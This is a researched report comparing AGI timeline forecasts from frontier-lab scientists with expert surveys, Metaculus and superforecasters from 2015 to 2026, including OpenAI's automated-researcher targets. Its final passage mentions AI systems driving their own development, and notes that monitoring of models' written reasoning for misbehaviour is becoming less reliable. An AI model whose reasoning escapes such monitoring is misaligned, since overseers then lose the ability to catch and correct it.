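# AGI forecasts by scientists at frontier AI labs, 2015–2026, compared with forecasters and expert surveys

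## Definitions of AGI and the forecasts made before ChatGPT (2015–2022)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive work. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train the most capable AI models and are trying to build AGI. Their chief scientists and research directors sometimes say in public when they expect it to arrive. Outside the labs, forecasts come from academics who survey AI researchers, volunteers on forecasting websites, and a few analysts who model AI progress.

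Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most forecasts from outside the AI labs put AGI around the middle of the century or later. The few dates from the labs were earlier. Nearly everyone has changed their forecast since. Comparing the years alone cannot show whether outsiders now agree with the labs, or how far to trust people who forecast the arrival of their own product, because forecasters mean different things by AGI and attach different probabilities to the years they name.

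### Four thresholds

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" allows for jobs that machines still do badly, and "autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to steer them. The Charter sets no test, so people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

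*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on the world, so it need not resemble a human mind. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 forecasting report for the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, used the term for software whose impact is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

Two more terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The research group AI Impacts has run this survey several times since 2016 among authors at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* is the point when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey team told respondents to consider feasibility rather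 than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job.

HLMI is the hardest of the four definitions to meet because it covers every task, whereas OpenAI's AGI covers most paid work. In a passage quoted in Rose Hadshar's review, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra calls HLMI a stronger condition than her own term, because machines that merely complement human workers could already be transformative. Full automation should be very close to HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) says that HLMI must logically come after full automation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) more cautiously says that HLMI either implies full automation or suggests that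 it is close. The survey respondents, however, predicted that HLMI would come decades before full automation.

### What a single year can mean

A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the remaining 48% covering later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The cumulative probability is then 10% by the end of 2027, 24% by the end of 2028, 36% by the end of 2029, 45% by the end of 2030 and 52% by the end of 2031.

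This person can truthfully say "there is a 10% chance by 2027", "the most likely year is 2028" or "the odds are even by 2031". The likeliest single year is the mode. The year in which the running total passes 50% is the median, and most comparisons between forecasters use it. The 10% figure is a lower percentile, the sort of number people quote when they want to know how soon they ought to be ready. Someone who heard only the three years might think that three people were disagreeing. (The forecast has no mean at all, since nobody can average in "never".)

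A company target is a date that managers set for their staff to work towards, and it need not come with a probability. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Its managers could think the odds of meeting that target are 80% or 30% and still have good reasons to announce it.

### How a survey or a website arrives at one year

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate when there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half get fixed years, such as 10 and 20 years after the survey, and estimate the probability of HLMI by each.

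Three points do not make a full forecast, so the analysts draw a smooth curve through them. They use the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. For respondent *i* they choose the cumulative curve F_i(t), the probability that HLMI has arrived by time *t*, that comes closest to the three answers, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between curve and answers. Then they average the curves of all *n* respondents:

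F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This procedure averages probabilities rather than dates. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the aggregate is 50%, which neither of them believes. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so the aggregate can't reflect a respondent's belief that HLMI may never happen.

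Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The two questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either version, so they combined them.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, works differently. Its users enter forecasts and revise them whenever they like, and the site combines them, giving more weight to people with better records. It has two long-running questions on AGI, whose conditions the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, summarises:

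- **Weakly general AI**, the easier question. The system must do well on the SAT (the American college admissions test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on 18 January 2020.
- **General AI**, the harder question. The system must answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and have the robotic skill to assemble a kit of parts, a Lego set in Alexander's summary. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020.

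Both questions also require the system to pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a human, and to explain its choices.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the robotics condition makes the harder question's definition of AGI too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI and a system could do remote office work or science without it. The article also calls the definition too lax because it has no condition covering long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

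### Early dates from the labs

Shane Legg published his best-known AGI forecast at the end of 2009, when he was a researcher at University College London and a year away from co-founding DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, an annual review of his predictions on his blog, he wrote that for ten years he had expected "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. He now estimated a full probability distribution, with a mode still at about 2025, an expected value (mean) of 2028, and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

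Legg extrapolated from fifty years of supercomputer speeds and expected machines capable of 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer, which left the algorithms. Neuroscience suggested to him that the brain used a kind of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that computer scientists already understood fairly well. He considered the cortex harder and did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon, but guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years.

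Carl Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could put 90% on such a narrow window when people of similar ability disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates roughly similar to his, but added that this was "quite likely a selection bias". The labs' forecasts have had the same problem ever since, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

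In a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, Legg again gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2028. TIME later described this as a prediction he had first made more than a decade earlier. He gave a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, well past the 2036 he had given two years before. At the end of 2011 he again gave a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, this time for a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. The median of such a curve falls between its mode and its mean, in this case at about 2027. Both 2025 and 2028 are therefore accurate reports of his forecast.

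OpenAI, which started in 2015, was more guarded. Its Charter says that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain" and gives no year. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, which means a median date less than two years away.

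Karen Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, an article for MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. This is weak evidence because Hao describes the vote as mostly a fun way to bond, the estimates differed widely, the voters included employees who were not scientists, and "likely" is not a specific probability. If it meant a better than even chance, the typical OpenAI employee in 2020 had a median date around 2035.

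### What outsiders expected

AI researchers in general expected a longer wait. In the spring of 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. The forecast for full automation of labour did not reach 50% until 2138, 122 years after the survey, although that milestone should come no later than HLMI.

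The 77-year gap between two nearly identical events is hard to explain as a considered opinion. Respondents who were asked about full automation had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to the forecasts.

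An earlier survey asked about an easier milestone and got earlier dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts gave even odds of this by around 2040 to 2050. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019 using a definition that required "every or almost every" task, and the researchers gave even odds by 2060. They also resurveyed a small group from the 2016 survey, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant.

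AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022, and 738 people replied, 17% of those contacted. The forecast date for HLMI was 2059. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) presents this as a timeline about eight years shorter than in 2016, since the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. The date itself was only two years earlier, and the difference shrank to one year when the team later cleaned the data and revised the date to 2060. The forecast date for full automation moved later, to 2164.

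Alexander checked the shorter-range predictions from the same surveys, such as when AI would write a good high-school essay. By his count, the 2016 group did well, with six milestones arriving later than expected and six earlier. The 2022 group did badly. They expected AI to win at the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten a champion in 2019. They also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed. Alexander suspects that people choose a time span that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years" or "about fifty", and give the same answer whenever they are asked.

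Cotra tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. Her 2020 report estimates how much computation the human brain performs, and from that how much would be needed to train a comparable AI. No one could afford that much in 2020, so the report projects when someone could, as computers get cheaper, economies grow and investors become willing to spend more. Her median for transformative AI was 2052. Her method treats computing power as the main constraint, whereas Legg thought it would soon stop being one. Cotra responded at length to the objection that having enough computing power does not mean knowing how to build a mind, and Alexander, for one, found her answers convincing. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected and partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative.

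The forecast for the easier of Metaculus's two AGI questions began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and then rose most of the way back. 80,000 Hours puts the site's median for AGI at 50 years away in 2020. That cannot have been its level all year, because Alexander puts both questions in the late 2030s or early 2040s at the time of Cotra's report. The lasting drop came in April 2022, when Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. PaLM was a larger model with no important new ideas, and it performed about as well as earlier trends had implied. Several forecasters said this mattered because it suggested that more spending alone could now produce progress.

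The Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in 2022 that included 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on nearer-term questions. About 33 of them answered a question on advanced AI. Their median date was 2060, with a range from 2035 to 2120, and 80,000 Hours gives their 25% date as 2048. The experts in the tournament gave 2046. The question required an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test, show broad expert knowledge, program at interview level and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had no robotics condition, so 80,000 Hours is not quite right to describe the definition as the one Metaculus uses. The superforecasters' late date was for a somewhat easier event than the one in the harder Metaculus question.

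Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply substitute for human labour or transform the economy just as deeply.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
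| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Full automation of labour | 2138 |
| OpenAI staff, in Hao's report | 2020 | AGI | about 2035, if "likely" means better than even |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| AI Impacts | summer 2022 | HLMI | 2059 |
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | Tournament criteria, no robotics | 2060 |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2022 | General AI, with robotics | 2040 |
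| Metaculus, easier question | October 2022 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |

The forecast from researchers in 2016 was 33 years later than Legg's. Part of that gap comes from definitions, since HLMI is a much higher bar than "roughly human level". Müller and Bostrom's respondents were given a bar nearer to Legg's and still gave dates 12 to 22 years later than his, so wording probably accounts for less than two-thirds of the gap and possibly only a third. The rest looks like real disagreement. The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, the year Legg considered most likely for human-level AGI.

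Later forecasts came close to Legg's. The easier Metaculus question had reached 2028 by 31 October 2022, and in early December 2026 the harder one stood at April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Legg's forecast has not yet been confirmed. The year he considered most likely has passed, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now applies the even odds by 2028 to "minimal AGI", his term for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Singling him out also involves some hindsight, since anyone who looks back for an early forecaster whose date held up will tend to find one. Still, he published his forecast before he had a company to promote, and he did not change the date when most of his field thought it decades too early.

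Just before ChatGPT's release, forecasters outside the labs no longer agreed with one another. Metaculus users and the tournament's superforecasters had seen the same models, but their forecasts that month on similar questions were 20 years apart. One tournament team attributed its internal disagreement to how much weight members gave the last year or two of results compared with about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI.

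## After ChatGPT: earlier dates from the labs and from forecasters (2022–2025)

Forecasters who followed AI closely had already brought their dates forward when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date on the easier Metaculus question had fallen from 2055 to 2028 by October 2022. These forecasters learned little from ChatGPT, which ran on a close relative of models that OpenAI had been selling to programmers for months. Most AI researchers changed their minds later. Their forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The date on the harder Metaculus question fell both before and after ChatGPT's release. It had dropped to 2040 by October 2022 and stood at 2031 in December 2024, after falling fastest in the first months of 2023.

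Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an excellent competition record, met on 21 January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release and seven weeks before GPT-4's. They gave AGI a 28% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2041. They defined AGI as a system that could pass for human under hostile questioning, even when its human rivals were in the top 5% and could consult experts. In September 2022, the group had given AGI a 32% chance within twenty years. The rise can't be a response to GPT-4's release, but some of it may come from a change in wording or in who took part.

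### GPT-4 and Hinton's change of mind

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored around the bottom tenth. Later analysts put GPT-4's rank lower, but nobody disputed that it had improved a great deal. OpenAI's engineers had also predicted GPT-4's final training loss (its average error in guessing the next piece of text) from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A lab could now estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it. But it couldn't tell from the loss which skills the model would have, so this was still some way from predicting AGI.

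Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow, at the start of May 2023. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Two days later he posted a new range of 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "without much confidence", and gave no probability.

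Hinton's reasons concerned how machines learn. He told MIT Technology Review that the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He took this as a sign that the training algorithm might be better at learning than the brain is. He also argued that digital models can share what they learn by copying it, which people can't do. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people learn most things from many fewer examples. The comparison with the brain therefore suggests that machines store knowledge efficiently, but is weaker evidence that they acquire it quickly.

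### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. The team found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six leading venues and offered them $50 to take part, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied.

The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2029 and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 774 who answered about full automation of labour gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, the latter down from 2164. Grace and colleagues checked whether the shift might have come from adding four venues to the two surveyed in 2022, and found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

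*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates in most groups they compared, but authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. These comparisons can't rule out that people who expect rapid progress were more likely to reply.

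The 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast is harder to explain because forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Respondents may have changed their minds about the hardest tasks, which the list mostly leaves out. Or ChatGPT may have changed the general mood about AI more than it changed views on particular tasks.

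The wording of the question still mattered a great deal. Respondents asked to name a year for each given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each given year put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the overall change since 2022. But the 2022 survey also used both wordings, and its combined figure of 37 years was longer than either group's in 2023.

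Wording may also explain most of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so a difference of opinion between the groups is an unlikely cause. As before, respondents asked about full automation first had to date particular jobs, ending with one they chose themselves as among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a late date for automating all jobs. Respondents asked about HLMI did not do this exercise. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question lacked this instruction, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for that to add decades.

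Averaging everyone's probability curves may then widen the gap. If many respondents think full automation is a century or more away, the average curve is nearly flat around the 50% mark. If it rose by one percentage point every eight years, a six-point change in average opinion would move the published date by 48 years, which is how far it fell between 2022 and 2023. The curve's true slope may differ, but a date taken from a flat stretch is a poor measure of how much people have changed their minds.

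AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to the two questions, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Any weighted average of the two curves would reach 50% between 2047 and 2116. Answers to a separate question support the early end of that range. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had progressed while they worked in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median projection of 19 years, or about 2042.

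AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median answer for when AI would solve a mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. (OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.) The 2054 date is seven years later than the 2023 group's date for machines that do every task better than people. Proving such a theorem is presumably one of those tasks, so either researchers had become much more cautious in 14 months or they don't connect forecasts about particular tasks with forecasts about all of them. The full-automation answers make the second explanation more plausible.

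### Reasoning models

By then some lab scientists had seen evidence that most of the survey's respondents had not. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He says he and a colleague spent that night at the office, taking in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime".

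Pachocki was still in his early thirties, so "in our lifetime" could mean anything up to half a century. He wrote the account three years later, by which time he knew how well the method had worked. Still, it shows that OpenAI's researchers had an important result more than a year before September 2024, when the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and outsiders could examine one.

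A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers start with an ordinary language model and train it further by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. They reward chains that end in a correct answer, so the model learns which ways of working tend to succeed. It can also backtrack when a step fails, and it does better when it has longer to think, as three researchers behind OpenAI's o1 discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of problems on a single attempt on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while GPT-4o, the company's best ordinary model, solved 12%.

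GPT-4 had shown that a larger model trained on more text would be more capable. By 2024 that approach seemed to be slowing down, and reasoning models gave the labs a second way to use computing power to make models more capable. How far this second approach could go was less clear. Pachocki told *Nature* in 2025 that reinforcement learning works best where answers are plainly right or wrong, but much valuable work doesn't have such answers. The Decoder's report on the interview, *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, also mentions a paper suggesting that such training only helps a model use abilities it already has.

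Pachocki gave Nature no date for AGI. As a student he had thought of mastering the board game Go as a distant milestone, until a DeepMind program beat a champion in 2016. Later milestones in conversation and mathematics were also reached sooner than he expected. A model that could do research on its own and produce economic value now came closest to his old idea of AGI. He expected "substantial progress" on autonomous research by the end of the decade, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that AI will be doing such research by 2030.

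John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the training that turns raw models into assistants, was more definite. In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked for his median date for AI taking over his job, and he answered "maybe five years", or about 2029. An AI that could do Schulman's job could help build its successors, so automating his job would matter more than automating most others, but the AI wouldn't necessarily be able to do everyone else's job.

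Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind and runs Google DeepMind, has said that the company's founders thought of AGI in 2010 as a twenty-year project, which would end in 2030. His forecasts from 2023 to 2025 varied around that date. In May 2023 he said AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In autumn 2024 he spoke of AGI in as soon as ten years, and by January 2025 of "probably three to five years". In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he put the chance at about 50% by 2030. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which must have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the kind of invention that led Einstein to relativity.

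Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, cited measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour in early 2025. Getting from an hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so at that rate models would reach it around the middle of 2029. In December 2025 Kaplan went further and told the Guardian that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years. He gave no probability. METR's trend isn't enough to establish this, because a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs and most white-collar work isn't programming.

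### Legg, Sutskever and LeCun

In December 2025, Shane Legg, by then Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, still gave even odds of AGI by 2028. The Decoder reports that he meant minimal AGI and expected full AGI three to six years after that. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including the ability to create new scientific theories and symphonies. Under his proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must first pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

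Whether this matches his 2011 forecast depends on what he meant by "human level" then. If he meant the abilities of a typical person, his date hasn't changed in 14 years, but if he meant everything the best human minds can do, it is now later, between 2031 and 2034. The 2011 wording allows either reading, but the first fits better. "Roughly human level" doesn't suggest exceptional ability, and when he repeated the 2028 date to Patel in October 2023, he again described a test based on what people can typically do.

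On the first reading, Legg has actually become more optimistic. The log-normal curve he gave at the end of 2011, counted from that date, puts 36% of the probability before the end of 2025 and 57% before the end of 2028. Someone who held to that curve and saw no AGI by the end of 2025 would discard the first 36% and rescale the rest:

(0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.33

The old forecast therefore implied about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2028 and an even chance only by late 2030. Legg instead gives an even chance by the end of 2028, so to keep the same date for so long, he had to become more confident as it approached.

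Ilya Sutskever may have moved the other way. In July 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he co-wrote an announcement that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade. In November 2025, now running his company Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He may have held the same opinion both times, since he wrote only "could" in 2023 and gave a wide range in 2025, but the emphasis is different.

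His view of the method had certainly changed. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records that he divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling up to 2025, with another age of research to follow. He predicted that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but not transform what they can do. Models did very well on tests but made elementary mistakes in real work, which he attributed to their generalising much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but was worse at the rest of the job than a talented friend who practised for 100.

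Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company at the end of 2025, had long rejected language models as a route to human-level AI. One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

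P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and at one in a hundred the chance is close to zero. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. The second assumption holds less well for reasoning models, which can detect a mistake and go back to correct it.

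His argument about data has held up better. In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that the text used to train a large model comes to roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes and would take a person about 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the physical world isn't in text, and that AI needs to learn from video or something like it to plan and act sensibly. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the ratio exaggerates the difference, though LeCun replies that repetition is what lets a system learn without a teacher. His argument is a strong objection to robots trained on text, but a weaker one if AGI is defined to cover only work done at a computer.

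LeCun's dates were closer to his opponents' than the tone of the argument suggests. In that interview he said human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. By October 2024 his estimate was "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates, and he said he didn't really disagree with OpenAI's chief executive about timing.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Event | Calendar years | Probability |
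|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 2028–2043 | None; "without much confidence" |
| Schulman | May 2024 | AI able to do his job | About 2029 | Asked for a median |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | By about 2034, perhaps much later | None |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | By 2030 | 50% |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Learning as well as a person, then superhuman | 2030–2045 | None |
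| Kaplan | December 2025 | Most white-collar work | 2027–2028 | None |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| Legg | December 2025 | Full AGI | 2031–2034, if minimal AGI comes in 2028 | None |

### Metaculus moves later in 2025

While Kaplan and Hassabis were giving dates of 2030 or sooner, Metaculus users' median forecast for the harder question moved from roughly 2031 to 2033 during 2025.

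Part of this shift came simply from a year passing without AGI. In December 2024 the users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, or about six percentage points a year in between. If they had put a similar probability on 2025, a year without AGI would push the median back by about half a year even if nobody learned anything else. The rest of the shift needs another explanation. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

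Forecasters were also unsure which trend to extend. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and Todd, who joined the LEAP forecasting panel that August, recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. His own forecasts often assumed a rate midway between the two. Forecasters who expected a return to the slower rate had good reason to move their dates later, while people inside the labs had less need to guess because they saw new models months before release.

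## Forecasts in 2026: dates for AGI and for automated AI research

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. He called neither system AGI. OpenAI treats both dates as targets and gives no probability for either.

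Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes an argument in *An Alien Mind* that may explain why the company gives dates for research ability rather than AGI, though he doesn't say so himself. He thinks machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, without matching them in all. If he is right, the date when AI reaches human level in everything matters less than the date when it can speed up work on its own successors. He also says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this low priority because he considers automated AI research more urgent.

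### The research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quoted the definition without the part about a few days, which made the goal look easier than it was, because a well-defined task could take ten minutes.

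OpenAI's evidence came from tasks its researchers gave to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

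The company published newer figures in November, this time for success without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents therefore did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

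Neither range reaches a few days, but the two figures allow a rough extrapolation. A 46% success rate means odds of 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, and a 35% rate means odds of 0.54, so the odds fell by a factor of about 0.63 when the length of the task doubled. Three working days is about two doublings beyond the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range:

0.54 × 0.63² ≈ 0.21, or a success rate of about 17%

By this estimate, agents in October could do roughly a sixth of three-day tasks without help. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If they held back tasks they expected agents to fail, the success rate for research as a whole would be lower.

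The announcement is defensible on OpenAI's own wording, because an intern who works "under human direction" can ask for help and the definition sets no success rate. Someone who took "intern" to mean a worker a manager could leave alone for three days would say OpenAI hadn't built one.

Between March and October 2026, the odds of unaided success rose by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. If the odds kept rising at those rates, the success rate on three-day tasks would go from about 17% to between 70% and 85% by March 2028. But a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing, and the evidence of progress there is weaker. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

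The most widely reported number from the September announcement is also of little help. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but as eWeek points out, this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The 2028 system may also be less independent than its name suggests. Kahn describes it as able to set its own research questions, with less human supervision, but in September OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The company could therefore meet the target while people still made the main decisions.

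### What OpenAI's leaders said in September

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the same day as the intern announcement. Based on internal results, he has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He thinks that, on the current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023, and that AI will increasingly drive its own development.

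Pachocki gives no year and no percentage. He strongly expects that progress *could* continue at this speed, which is weaker than forecasting that it will. Still, he had gone further than in 2025, when he told *Nature* only that he expected substantial progress on autonomous research by the end of the decade. Outsiders can't check the internal results. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning its models write out, and this is becoming less reliable, so Pachocki expects progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted.

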